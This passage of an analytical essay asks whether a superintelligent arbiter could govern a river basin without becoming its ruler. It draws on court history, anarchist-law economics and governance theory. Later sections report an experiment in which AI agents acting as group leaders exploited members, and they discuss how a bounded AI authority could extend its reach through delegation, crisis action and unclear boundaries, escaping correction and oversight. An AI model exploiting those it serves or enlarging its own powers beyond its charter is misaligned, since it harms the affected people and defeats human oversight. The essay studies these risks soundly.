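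The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen replied in *On the Unsustainability of Constitutional Pluralism* (2016) that no union can work if each member may decide which common rules bind it. In his view, a state whose constitution conflicts with EU law can change the constitution, persuade the others to change the law, or leave. Kelemen and Laurent Pech later argued that the Hungarian and Polish governments were using pluralist language as cover for dismantling independent courts. Martin Loughlin objected on conceptual grounds in *Constitutional Pluralism: An Oxymoron?* (2014), arguing that a constitution establishes the unity of a political order, so a constitutional order with several final authorities is a contradiction in terms.

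Loughlin may be right about the word "constitutional", but we can't infer from that whether the arrangement can last. Two incompatible claims to supremacy have coexisted in Europe since the 1970s, and for most of that time goods crossed borders and judges applied EU law every day. Kelemen's objection is more serious, because the German court's 2020 ruling and the Polish tribunal's 2021 rulings rested on formally similar claims. Pluralists can say that the German court acted in good faith and gave a reason that could be answered, while the Polish tribunal served a party that wanted to control judges. Most observers would agree. But any body with the power to certify which national courts are acting in good faith would become the supreme judge, and without such a body, any government can claim that its court is acting as the German court did.

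Pluralism seems to depend on restraint by both courts, and perhaps on each being able to hurt the other. The Court of Justice needs German judges to apply its rulings, and Germany needs the Union to stay intact. The Solange threats worked partly because the German court rarely had to carry them out.

### The court that one member shut down

When countries founded the WTO in 1995, they made its rulings almost automatically binding. Under the earlier system, a country that lost could block the ruling against it. Under the new one, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. In return for giving up their veto, members could appeal to a permanent Appellate Body of seven people serving four-year terms. The rules barred its decisions from adding to any member's rights or obligations.

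The Appellate Body went further than some members expected. It told the panels that heard cases first to follow its earlier decisions unless they had very good reasons not to. It also ruled repeatedly against the United States for ignoring fairly priced sales when calculating duties on unfairly cheap imports. The United States believed its negotiators had kept the right to use this method, and administrations of both parties complained that the judges were inventing obligations.

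Three quarters of the members could correct such rulings by adopting a binding interpretation of the agreements, much as three of the basin's four authorities can overturn a ruling. Members have never used this power. Most did not want to help the United States undo its defeats.

A country could also refuse to comply. The WTO can't fine anyone, so it lets the winner raise trade barriers against the loser. That works well for the European Union but badly for a small country. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling, and the WTO allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year. Trade barriers on that scale would have had almost no effect on the American economy, and they would mostly have hurt Antiguans.

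The United States instead used its power to block appointments. Every member had to agree to each appointment, so any one of them could leave a seat empty. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge because it disliked his rulings, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The body needed three judges to hear an appeal, and on 11 December 2019 it had only one.

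A World Trade Organization panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can appeal to a court with no judges and leave the case there for good. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Indonesia did it after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did it after losing over its steel tariffs. A losing country can therefore veto a ruling again, a power that members gave up in 1995.

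By 2025, about 130 WTO members had proposed filling the seats on its Appellate Body more than eighty times. The United States refused each time, under both Trump and Biden, and the body still had no judges at the end of that year. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute, whose participants agree to send their appeals to arbitrators from a common list. They now account for more than half of world trade, though few disputes have reached the arbitrators. Ostrom would have hoped for this response, in which willing members make a new court when the old one fails. But the United States, the WTO's most powerful member and the one that most needs a judge over it, has not joined.

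### Who kept a veto

All three courts read their powers broadly, and each extended its reach through interpretation. They differed in what the governments could do about it.

| | Who carries out its rulings | Who appoints the judges | How governments can reverse a ruling on the basic text | Rival courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | State and federal officials, with the president's help if they refuse | The president and the Senate | An amendment that three quarters of the states ratify | State courts, which it can overrule on federal law |
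| Court of Justice of the EU | National courts and governments, under threat of fines | The member governments together | A treaty change that every member accepts | National constitutional courts |
| WTO Appellate Body | The losing country, under threat of the winner's trade barriers | Every WTO member, each with a veto | An interpretation by three quarters of members | None until 2019, then voluntary arbitration |

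None of the three courts meets the tests for a hidden apex. Each depended on others to enforce its rulings, and people outside the court controlled its membership. The Supreme Court comes closest from the states' point of view, because the help it needs comes mostly from another part of the national government. The Civil War also settled that a state can't leave the Union. Britain, by contrast, left the European Union in 2020, and one of its government's stated aims was to end the Court of Justice's authority over British law.

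A veto over appointments proved far more powerful than a right to overturn rulings, but also far cruder. Overturning a ruling takes a large majority, which seldom forms, but a single government can keep a seat empty, and then everyone loses the court. If the basin required all four authorities to renew the arbiter's mandate, the upstream town could end the mandate to avoid paying for a flood wall.

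Three cases can't show how often arbiters become rulers. These courts are famous because they became powerful or broke down, and an arbiter that stayed within its role for a century would attract much less study. The European case also can't show how much power would have moved to Brussels without the Court of Justice. Human judges retire, disagree with each other and can hear only so many cases, so the record of these courts may understate how far a superintelligent arbiter's reach would grow.

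The Water Tribunal of Valencia also issues final rulings, but its reach hasn't grown. Its judges rule on single incidents, such as whether one farmer diverted a channel on one day. The three larger courts had to decide what phrases such as "commerce among the several states" would mean in every later dispute. Finality alone therefore doesn't explain why the larger courts' reach grew. The more likely cause is their power to interpret meta-rules, which would be the arbiter's third job in the basin.

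## Whether agreements can be enforced without a ruler

The American, European and WTO judges relied on governments with soldiers to carry out their rulings. The river basin has no government above its four authorities. The downstream town has built the flood wall and the upstream town won't pay its half, so either somebody must force it to pay or refusing must leave it worse off than paying. Hobbes had little hope for the second, since he thought agreements without force behind them were mere words. Several philosophers and economists have imagined people with no ruler at all, then worked out whether agreements hold and whether a ruler appears anyway.

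### Nozick's protection agencies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people who have rights but no state. They hire private agencies to protect them, judge their complaints and collect compensation. Sooner or later a client of one agency accuses a client of another, and the two agencies reach different verdicts. Nozick considered three possible outcomes.

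Nozick described three ways a conflict between private protection agencies could end. One agency may win every fight, until the loser's clients switch to it. Or each agency may win the fights near its own headquarters, and people move house or change agencies until each territory has only one. If the agencies are evenly matched, they will want to avoid endless expensive battles, so they agree to send their disagreements to a third judge or agree on rules about which agency handles which cases. Both agencies survive, but Nozick thought they had become parts of "one unified federal judicial system". In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under a common system that judges their claims and enforces their rights. He thought this looked very much like a minimal state, although nobody had set out to create one.

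Most markets don't end with one dominant firm. Nozick argued that protection is different because its value is relative. A second-best bakery still sells edible bread, but a second-best protection agency loses whenever its clients quarrel with clients of the best one, so customers leave, and each departure makes it weaker.

Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted no state at all, replied to Nozick in an essay that Mises Daily carried. He objected that Nozick assumed protection agencies act in good faith, although in any battle at least one side must be the aggressor. He also thought war would be bad business, because it is expensive and drives customers away. Reason's *The Anarchist Reply* added that the agencies, like other firms, become less efficient beyond a certain size, so they needn't merge into one.

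These replies count against Nozick's first two outcomes but barely apply to the third. Libertarianism.org's essay on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* points out that Rothbard also expected agencies to agree on ways to settle disputes and to suppress outlaws, but he thought the result would be stable and would not be a state.

That disagreement is partly about the word "state". The third outcome also covers two different arrangements, which matters more for the basin. Agencies that share one appeals court have a single final judge, while agencies that only share rules about who handles which case may have a dozen final judges. Nozick gave good reasons to expect a common system among agencies that want peace. Vincent Ostrom would have agreed, since he thought polycentric order needs shared rules. But Nozick's argument doesn't require the common system to have a single final judge.

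### Agencies that cooperate can also collude

*Law as a Public Good* (Cowen, 1992) argues that protection agencies able to share courts would also be able to form a cartel. Unlike a supermarket, a protection agency can't ignore its rivals, because its customers want verdicts that other agencies will respect. Cowen calls this a network industry, like banking, where each bank must accept the others' cheques.

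An ordinary cartel tends to collapse when a member secretly cuts its prices or a newcomer undercuts everyone. A network of agencies can expel the member and refuse to deal with the newcomer, and few customers will use an agency whose verdicts nobody respects. The network needs this power to deal with outlaw agencies that protect criminals, but it can also use it to shut out honest competitors, divide the territory among its members and start collecting taxes.

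David Friedman, an economist who defends private law, disagreed in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Friedman expected outlaw agencies to lose their customers without anyone organizing against them. He also expected so many agencies that collusion would be difficult. Cowen replied that an agency might attract plenty of customers by promising never to hand them over for trial, so the others would have to act together to stop it. He added that the world already has many police forces and local governments, which in his view still collude. For him, the relevant number is "the number of sources for final-order arbitration", which is one in the basin.

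In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, Bryan Caplan (1993), another economist, argued that the network could sustain a boycott of thieves but not of honest newcomers. He pointed out that people who refuse to deal with a thief are protecting themselves, while a firm that refuses to deal with an honest newcomer gives up a profitable trade, mostly for the benefit of the cartel's other members. In a letter to Caplan, Levy (1993) liked the distinction but noted that it assumes more than one network. If there is only one, a member that breaks any boycott risks expulsion from the whole industry, so joining the boycott is in its own interest.

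In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, Caplan and Stringham (2003) based their reply on self-enforcing rules, which each party keeps because breaking them would leave that party worse off, given what the others will do. Driving on the right is the usual example. They argued that peaceful arbitration is self-enforcing, whereas a cartel is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each member gains by cheating whatever the others do.

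Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, conceded that a cartel takes more organization than arbitration does, but denied that arbitration is as easy as agreeing on which side of the road to drive on. When two agencies confront each other, each would rather back down than fight, but would much rather the other backed down. An arbitrator can solve this by announcing whose turn it is to give way. But the agencies must first agree on who arbitrates, under what rules, who may join, and what happens to a member that ignores a ruling. A group organized enough to decide all this can also forbid its members to arbitrate with a new agency, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. Young Guns must then either fight every case or give way in every case, and either will ruin it.

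Their best example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s because football had become too violent and somebody had to write and enforce rules. In 1952 the association began using the same enforcement system to punish members that paid their players. It then held down players' compensation for decades, and a rival association didn't stop it.

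In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, the economist Hanson (2000) agreed with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers, with Caplan that there was reason to hope the network effects are weak, and with Cowen that collusion is a serious concern. As a compromise, he proposed private law under antitrust regulation. This seems sensible, but it needs a regulator with power over all the agencies, which the anarchists had hoped to avoid.

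Caplan's criteria suggest that the basin's network would be strong enough to support a cartel. He thought protection agencies would form a weak network because most crime is local. Agencies in Los Angeles would rarely deal with agencies in Boston, and could settle the occasional case by direct agreement. He expected a network to be strong if its members deal with each other constantly and if it owns something they can't supply themselves, such as Visa's central computer. The basin's four authorities share one river, and their arbiter would be even harder for them to supply themselves than Visa's computer. If the farmers founded their own irrigation district, the four could vote to keep it out of the charter. Nobody could then enforce an agreement with the new district, so few people would sign one. The arbiter would help sustain a cartel just by hearing only the cases that the charter sends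 it.

### A judge who keeps records

Cowen's network can use force. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge could enforce rulings without it. They considered the medieval fairs of Champagne, in northern France, where merchants from distant places promised each other goods for later delivery. A merchant could deliver worthless goods and never come back. Since the judge couldn't reach someone who had left, they asked why anyone would pay damages.

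In the game, two traders meet and each chooses to be honest or to cheat. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner loses. If both cheat, neither earns anything, which is the same as not trading. No two traders meet twice.

If everyone knew everyone else's record, traders could boycott cheats, and honesty would pay even though the victim never sees the cheat again. But in a large community it costs too much to keep everybody informed about everybody. Without that information, everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues therefore add a judge, and each round has six steps:

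1. Before trading, each trader may pay the judge a fee to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim may complain to the judge, which also costs money. Only traders who paid for the search in step 1 may complain.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force the payment.
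6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any unpaid judgment.

Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat who doesn't pay loses all future trade. This boycott is self-interested in Caplan's sense. A debtor with no future trade to lose has no reason to be honest, so traders lose nothing by refusing to deal with one.

The restriction in step 3 also gives traders a reason to search the records. Searches help the whole community by making boycotts possible, but each trader would like to leave the expense to others. Because only traders who searched can complain, anyone who skips the search gives their partner an incentive to cheat.

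The damages have to be the right size. They must cost the cheat at least as much as cheating gained, and they must cover the victim's expense in complaining. But they can't cost more than the cheat's future trade is worth, or the cheat will leave and never pay. Let *a* be what a cheat earns, *Q* the search fee, *C* the cost of a complaint, *f(J)* what it costs to pay a judgment of size *J*, and *δ* the weight a trader gives to the next trade compared with the present one. Honest trade is then stable if

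(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of a − 1 and f(C).

The left side is the value of all future trade. Milgrom and colleagues give an example in which the conditions only just hold. Honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7. The search costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, each trade is valued at nine tenths of the one before it, and the victim receives half of what the cheat pays. Cheating gains 6, so the judgment must cost the cheat at least 6. At 6, the victim receives 3, which just covers the complaint. Each future trade is worth 2/3 after the search fee, and with the discount all of them together are worth 6, so the cheat is just willing to pay. If the judgment cost 7, the cheat would do better to refuse and give up future trade.

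So a judge without force has real power, but only up to the value of the debtor's future dealings. The upstream town will pay its half of the flood wall if it needs the basin's cooperation more than the money. If the wall costs the town more than it expects to gain from working with its neighbours, an arbiter that only keeps records can't collect. The boycott may also be harder to organize than among merchants, because the health cooperative has members in the upstream town and would hurt them by refusing to deal with the town.

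Historians don't accept this account of the fairs. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and a dedicated public court sat throughout each one. The legal scholar Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that medieval merchants had little need for a law of their own. Even Milgrom and colleagues mention that the fairs controlled who came in and locked up merchants caught cheating. The fairs therefore aren't evidence that a judge worked without force, though the game is still good evidence that one could.

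Two remarks in the paper also suggest that records tend to end up in one place. Smaller fairs had trouble competing with Champagne, because a merchant could cheat at one of them and return to Champagne in good standing. States later took over enforcement, and Milgrom and colleagues think their advantage was lower cost, since nobody has to pay for a search before every trade if the police can seize a debtor's goods. A community, including the basin, may therefore be tempted to hand enforcement to a central power simply because it is cheaper, even though the old system works.

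### The judge who asks for a bribe

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge, who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to falsely report an unpaid judgment against the trader if the bribe isn't paid. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the victim can't warn anybody.

Even so, the judge may have no reason to try extortion. Traders expect that anyone who pays once will face a new demand in every later round, for as much as the trade could yield. A trader who has never paid therefore refuses, sits out that round and returns for the next one. The judge gets no bribe and loses the fee for the search, and so earns more by judging than by making threats.

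This works only if the trader does better by refusing than by giving in. A trader who gives in has no future worth protecting, and so may as well cheat that day's partner too. In the example above, that would earn 7, minus the bribe and a third for the search. Refusing earns nothing that day but preserves future trade worth 6. If the bribe were one half, giving in would leave the trader with a little over 6, so the trader would pay. The same community can therefore just about support an honest judge but can't resist a corrupt one. If cheating earned 6 instead of 7, it could resist the corrupt judge as well.

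Milgrom and colleagues thought a different bribe was the hardest to prevent, in which a debtor pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. Both gain at the expense of a stranger who deals with the debtor later.

A well-intentioned arbiter wouldn't take bribes, but the basin's authorities would still need some similar protection against its mistakes. The merchants are protected because they can sit out a round and the judge wants their fees. A clinic can't sit out a dry summer, and an arbiter that doesn't need the clinic's fees loses nothing if the clinic stays away. The arbiter would then have no reason to listen to the clinic except its own good intentions.

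### When everyone reacts to a breach

Barry Weingast, who helped devise the law-merchant game, later asked the same question about rulers. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), he modelled a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can respect both groups' rights or take something from one of them. Each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler or give way. A group that challenges the ruler loses something by doing so, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join in.

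A clever ruler takes from one group and leaves the other alone, or gives it a share. The victims give way because they can't win by themselves, and the favoured group has no immediate reason to help them. This outcome is stable and can last indefinitely, and the people suffering under it aren't being stupid or cowardly.

The model has another stable outcome, in which both groups challenge any breach, whichever of them it hurts. The favoured group joins in because it expects to need help later and won't get any if it stood by the first time. The ruler foresees the challenge and keeps to the limits, which makes them self-enforcing. Weingast's answer to Hobbes is that citizens can punish a ruler themselves, without a higher judge.

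But the groups must agree in advance on what counts as a breach, because nobody wants to challenge the ruler alone. Weingast thought constitutions and political pacts help by stating limits that everybody can see. His main example was England, where the Tories supported the Crown while it suppressed their rivals, the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 the two parties combined to remove him. The settlement that followed listed things a king may not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent.

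If an arbiter in the basin wrongly gave the clinic's water to the two towns, even by honest mistake, it would be in the position of Weingast's clever ruler. The cooperative would object, but the towns would have more water, and they would have reason to support the cooperative only if they thought the next mistake might go against them.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, worked with Weingast on who defines a violation. Their paper *What Is Law?* (2012) describes buyers who can punish a dishonest seller only by all refusing to buy. Each buyer has a private opinion about what counts as cheating, so to boycott the same sellers at the same time, they need an institution that classifies behaviour as wrongful or acceptable. Buyers follow its classification without police to enforce it, because other buyers do and because it protects their own interests often enough to be worth supporting.

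Hadfield and Weingast used this to explain why law has some familiar features. Rules have to be public and fairly stable, or people can't predict what others will punish. The reasoning has to be impersonal, so that someone who loses one case can expect the same rule to help in another. On this view, a court mainly creates common knowledge about what counts as a wrong, and other people do the enforcing. Hart had grounded legal authority in what officials accept, and Hadfield and Weingast add a reason why ordinary people would keep acting on that authority.

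Their theory also gives the best argument in this literature for having a single arbiter. If two rival institutions classified the same act differently, the boycott would split and neither institution could deter anyone. Much the same happened in Poland's dispute over its constitutional tribunal, where each camp obeyed the judges it recognized.

If the arbiter itself oversteps the charter, and the four authorities normally wait for its ruling before they act together, they will be waiting for it to rule against itself. It may sincerely believe that it hasn't committed a breach. The cooperative then sees a breach, the towns see a ruling that there was none, and the joint challenge never starts. Weingast's remedy needs limits that people can recognize without asking the arbiter, such as "The arbiter may not hold the towns' money" rather than "The arbiter may not exceed its proper role".

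### When members can only leave one at a time

People who can't organize a joint challenge may still be able to leave. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) worked out how well the threat of leaving protects them, then watched AI agents play the resulting game.

In the model, people can look after themselves or join a group whose leader, called the centre, makes decisions for them. Every group pays the same fixed fee each round and splits it equally, so people in larger groups each pay less. The centre can exploit a member, gaining what the member loses. Members are locked in for a set number of rounds. After that, an exploited member may notice and leave, which raises the centre's share of the fee.

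A centre that cares only about its own payoff will leave a member alone if

p × δ^L × D(m) ≥ d × (1 − δ^L).

Here *p* is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves, *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round, *L* is the number of locked-in rounds, and *d* is the centre's gain per round from exploiting one member. *D(m)* is the increase in the centre's share of the fee when a group of size *m* loses one member. With a fee of 1, it equals 1/(m − 1) − 1/m.

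For the experiment, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the gain at 0.4, the lock-in at five rounds and the chance of continuing at 99%, and every exploited member had to leave. Losing one member must then cost the centre at least about 0.0206 per round to deter it. Over the five rounds, exploiting one member brings in about 1.96 on average, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. The loss depends on the size of the group:

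| Size of group, including the centre | Cost per round of losing one member | Expected total cost | Does the threat of leaving work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0238 | 2.26 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.0179 | 1.70 | No |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | No |

Groups also have a minimum size. An agent alone pays a fee of 1 a round. Members of a group split that fee, but each loses another 0.6 by giving up control of their own affairs. In a group of two, each member loses 1.1 in total, so joining is worthwhile only in groups of three or more. Placing all thirty agents in groups that are both worth joining and safe from exploitation requires at least five groups. One big group would save the most in fees, but its centre would have almost no reason to care whether any particular member stayed.

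That is a real worry about an arbiter that serves everybody, but the basin is small enough to avoid it, at least on these numbers. Four authorities and an arbiter make a group of five, and if one authority left, the loss would be 0.05 per round, well above the threshold. If the same system served thousands of river basins, it would lose practically nothing when one town left. Whether the threat works also depends on the lock-in period. If members could leave after every round instead of every fifth, the threat would work in groups of up to sixteen. With twenty locked-in rounds, it would fail in any group larger than three.

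The result changes if members leave together. Suppose the centre of a group of thirty exploits one member and all twenty-nine others leave for good. By the same arithmetic, the centre loses about 92 to gain about 2. In a large group, then, the threat to leave fails when a member would leave alone. Weingast makes the same point with a different model. This suggests that the ability to act together protects the units better than limiting how many of them the arbiter serves.

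Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game ten times with thirty AI agents, all copies of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. In five runs, all the agents began in a single group under one centre. In the other five, each agent began alone and could volunteer to lead. Each run lasted twenty epochs of five rounds, and agents could leave, join or start a group between epochs. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own payoff and described exploitation neutrally as "alternative treatment".

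Several centres kept appearing, but the arrangements weren't stable. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted an epoch as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members, and 117 of the 200 epochs qualified. Every run was polycentric at some point, including those that began under one centre. Groups grew to as many as fourteen members because big groups took few resources to maintain. The centres then exploited people, the victims left, and new groups formed.

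Members gained little from having several centres. In the runs that began with everyone alone, the centres took 91.9% of the gains from sharing costs. In the runs that began under a single centre, they took 104.4%, so the members as a whole ended up worse off than if they had all stayed alone. After the first epoch, members spent 42.2% of their time under exploitation in the first case and 52.9% in the second. Members did better when power started out dispersed, but with only five runs of each kind, the difference is suggestive at best.

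Exploiting members did the centres little harm, mainly because they could replace those who left. The formula assumes that a member who leaves is gone for good, but in the experiment new members could join, and those who had left could later regain the option of returning. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also showed a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that Luna's centres had faced. Sol chose to start exploiting someone in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. In the situations where only Sol chose to exploit someone, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher fees after members leave, and Sol's mostly concerned how soon others would take their place. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but Sol's reasoning was sound, because a centre that can readily replace its members has little to fear from losing one.

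These centres were instructed to be self-interested, so their behaviour is no guide to how often a well-intentioned arbiter would mistreat anyone. The formula is more relevant because it measures how much pressure a member can apply if the arbiter's good intentions fail or turn out to be mistaken.

The centres in the experiment also had no arbiter above them and no disputes that needed one, since no centre could claim another's members and nobody argued about what the rules meant. The software collected the fees, held members to their five rounds and removed the exploited ones afterwards. It enforced the rules on all thirty agents perfectly and without discretion. The basin's arbiter would have discretion, because it would also decide which acts count as exploitation and who is free to leave.

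## What changes when the arbiter is a superintelligence

None of the three courts became supreme in practice, because other people carried out their rulings and chose their members. The judges also had to persuade their colleagues, and outside lawyers could follow and attack their arguments. Constitutions created some of these restraints, but others exist because judges are human. A charter could therefore copy every rule that governs a court and still leave a superintelligent arbiter without those human restraints.

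### What holds human judges back

A court relies on other people to carry out its orders. A president can decline to enforce an order, as Jackson did in Georgia, and a bailiff or engineer who finds it outrageous can fail to carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people control institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. Both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought.

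In the basin, this could happen without anyone deciding on it. A water engineer retires, and the downstream town doesn't hire a successor because automatic valves run by the arbiter cost less and leak less. Twenty years later, the town still has a legal right to refuse a ruling, but nobody on its staff can open the sluice by hand.

For now, AI arbitrators need human courts at least as much as human arbitrators do. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the winner of an American arbitration can ask a court to confirm the award, which makes it enforceable by the state. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) argues that courts can't confirm an award that a machine made by itself, because Congress had human arbitrators in mind and let courts cancel awards for faults such as corruption. Two companies can sign a binding contract to obey a machine, but Evans thinks the machine's decision still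 isn't an "award" under the act. The law professor Imre Szalai argues that the act is flexible enough to cover AI if both sides knowingly choose it. Even if Evans is right, Congress could amend the act, and an arbiter that could carry out its own decisions, for example by operating valves, wouldn't need a court to enforce them.

Judges also retire, and their successors sometimes change course, as new American justices did after *Garcia*. An AI system has no retirement date, and updating it is the closest equivalent to appointing a new judge. Whoever can retrain the system can therefore choose the judge. If that is the company that built it, the company is the body to examine. If nobody can retrain it, a mistaken reading of "basin safety" could last as long as the system does.

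A judge's colleagues may disagree, and a dissent gives the losing side a worked-out argument that may win later. Nine copies of one AI system would probably all make the same mistake, so a panel of them would be unlikely to produce such a dissent.

Human courts also have to guess how governments will react, and the WTO's Appellate Body guessed badly. An arbiter that could predict reactions accurately might never issue a ruling that the engineers would refuse to carry out. It could do this with good intentions, by wording each decision so the upstream mayor can accept it. But if every ruling suits its audience, the lack of protest is weak evidence that the rulings are right. The arbiter would probably also write most of the forecasts and inspection reports that residents use to judge its work.

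### Rost's bounded superintelligence

The fullest study of this problem is Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. It argues that theories of government take for granted a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Citizens can check their rulers only if they can understand roughly what the rulers are doing. To find out what happens without that similarity, Rost specifies a "bounded superintelligent authority" that meets five conditions:

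1. The system is far more capable than any person or institution across many of the matters that governments deal with, and it has a defined role in a structure with several levels.
2. A constitution limits it to a stated field, such as checking that states comply with a treaty.
3. Lower levels keep full authority over everything they haven't delegated to it.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
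5. They must periodically decide whether to renew it.

Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The result is close to the safer version of the basin's charter. Rost tries out each of six dimensions on a human institution, then uses them to judge the result.

| Dimension | What it asks | Human comparison | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A secret formula that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend | Fails if the reasoning is beyond human understanding |
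| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalize it? | Central banks | Every part weakens at once |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails because of the gap in capability |
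| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Limits erode, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it fails? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Too much depends on one system, but better design might help |

A proposal has to meet all six criteria, which Rost admits no existing institution does perfectly. The superintelligent authority fails four for structural reasons: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of something so much more capable than humans.

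Rost distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to follow a decision. The risk-scoring formula was opaque because the company that sold it kept it secret, so publishing it would have solved the problem. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult the scores, with written warnings, but the judges still had to decide the sentence themselves. A superintelligence's reasoning, by contrast, might be incomprehensible even to people who could see all of it.

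Rost's most important claim for the basin is that checks which fail separately in human institutions would fail together under a superintelligent arbiter. A central bank may explain its thinking badly, but it still has to answer questions from legislators, whose economists can see whether it met its inflation target. If the answers are poor, politicians can replace the governor. With a superintelligence, all of these checks depend on whether the overseers can tell good performance from bad.

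Suppose the clinic believes that the arbiter misjudged how much water the basin had left. It can demand reasons, complain to the review panel, or ask the other authorities to dismiss the arbiter. All three protections depend on somebody being able to work out whether the arbiter was wrong, so the clinic has no real protection if only the arbiter can model the river.

This is a serious problem for checks that depend on a diagnosis, but some checks don't. A fixed term ends whether or not anyone understands the arbiter's reasoning, and Rost's specification includes periodic renewal. The United States was able to keep WTO judges' seats empty without proving that the judges were wrong. Such checks are crude, and people may use them against a good arbiter, but a gap in intelligence doesn't disable them.

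For the same reason, Rost goes too far in treating the capability gap as a source of domination by itself. An arbiter doesn't need superior intelligence to close a valve. The downstream town is at the arbiter's mercy if the arbiter controls the valves or can persuade the people who control them to do almost anything. Greater capability makes both more likely, but a charter can affect whether the arbiter controls the valves, and nobody yet knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

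### How the job could grow

Rost describes three routes by which a bounded authority could outgrow its bounds, and none of them requires it to want more power.

The first is voluntary delegation. The arbiter settles the basin's water disputes so well that the towns ask it to set the budget for maintaining the flood wall. A few years later the cooperative, tired of arguments about waiting lists, asks it to assign patients to doctors. Each decision is sensible, lawful and informed. After ten such decisions the towns have little left to decide, although nobody voted for that outcome.

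Something like this may have begun on a small scale. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private arbitration service, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), promised to expand the service to more industries, more kinds of case and larger claims. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association expects to reach consumer and employment law eventually. Both sides have to opt in, as in Rost's first route.

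Rost's second route is action in a crisis. A tanker overturns upstream at three in the morning and spills solvent into the river. The arbiter has no power under the charter to act before somebody brings a dispute, but it shuts both towns' water intakes within a minute and nobody drinks the solvent. When the four authorities meet a week later, they can hardly condemn the rescue, so they approve it, and everyone now expects the arbiter to do the same next time. Rost points out that the skill that makes such an intervention succeed also makes approval afterwards likely.

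Unclear boundaries are the third route. The river authority's case about "basin safety" began with fertilizer. But how much fertilizer farmers use depends on what they plant, which depends on loans, grain prices and the road to the market. An arbiter that understands these connections can truthfully say that a ruling on the river is incomplete without a ruling on the road. A human court's ignorance limits its reach, because it would miss most of these connections and leave the road alone.

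Rost proposes a different remedy for each route: a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to decide where the boundaries lie. The hard-to-amend constitution needs care in the basin, because requiring four signatures both to expand and to reduce the arbiter's powers would stop the towns from taking powers back as well as from giving too many away.

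The boundary reviewer needs real authority. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a draft EU law on collective action by workers went beyond the Union's proper role. The Commission withdrew the draft, but it cited a lack of support among governments, and the rules would have let it proceed despite the objections. The reviewer also has to understand the case, so Rost may be too optimistic in calling this a problem of design. A panel that can't follow the arbiter's model of the river can't tell whether the road affects the river. It could still enforce a blunter limit, such as a ban on any ruling about roads, but this would lead to some bad outcomes for the river.

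### Whether Rost assumed the answer

Rost takes the six dimensions from democratic and republican theorists, who value reasons that citizens can understand, and applies them to a system defined by exceeding human understanding. It's hard to see how the system could have passed. Rost raises this objection and replies that the test doesn't fail everything, because human institutions get varied results on the same dimensions. Central banks, for example, do well on accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. Rost also argues that the failures are informative even if they were predictable, because they expose an assumption that political theorists never had to state.

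The first reply doesn't answer the objection. A height limit also gives varied results for children, but its result for a giraffe is known in advance. Human institutions are all comprehensible, so their varied results can't show that the test is fair to something incomprehensible.

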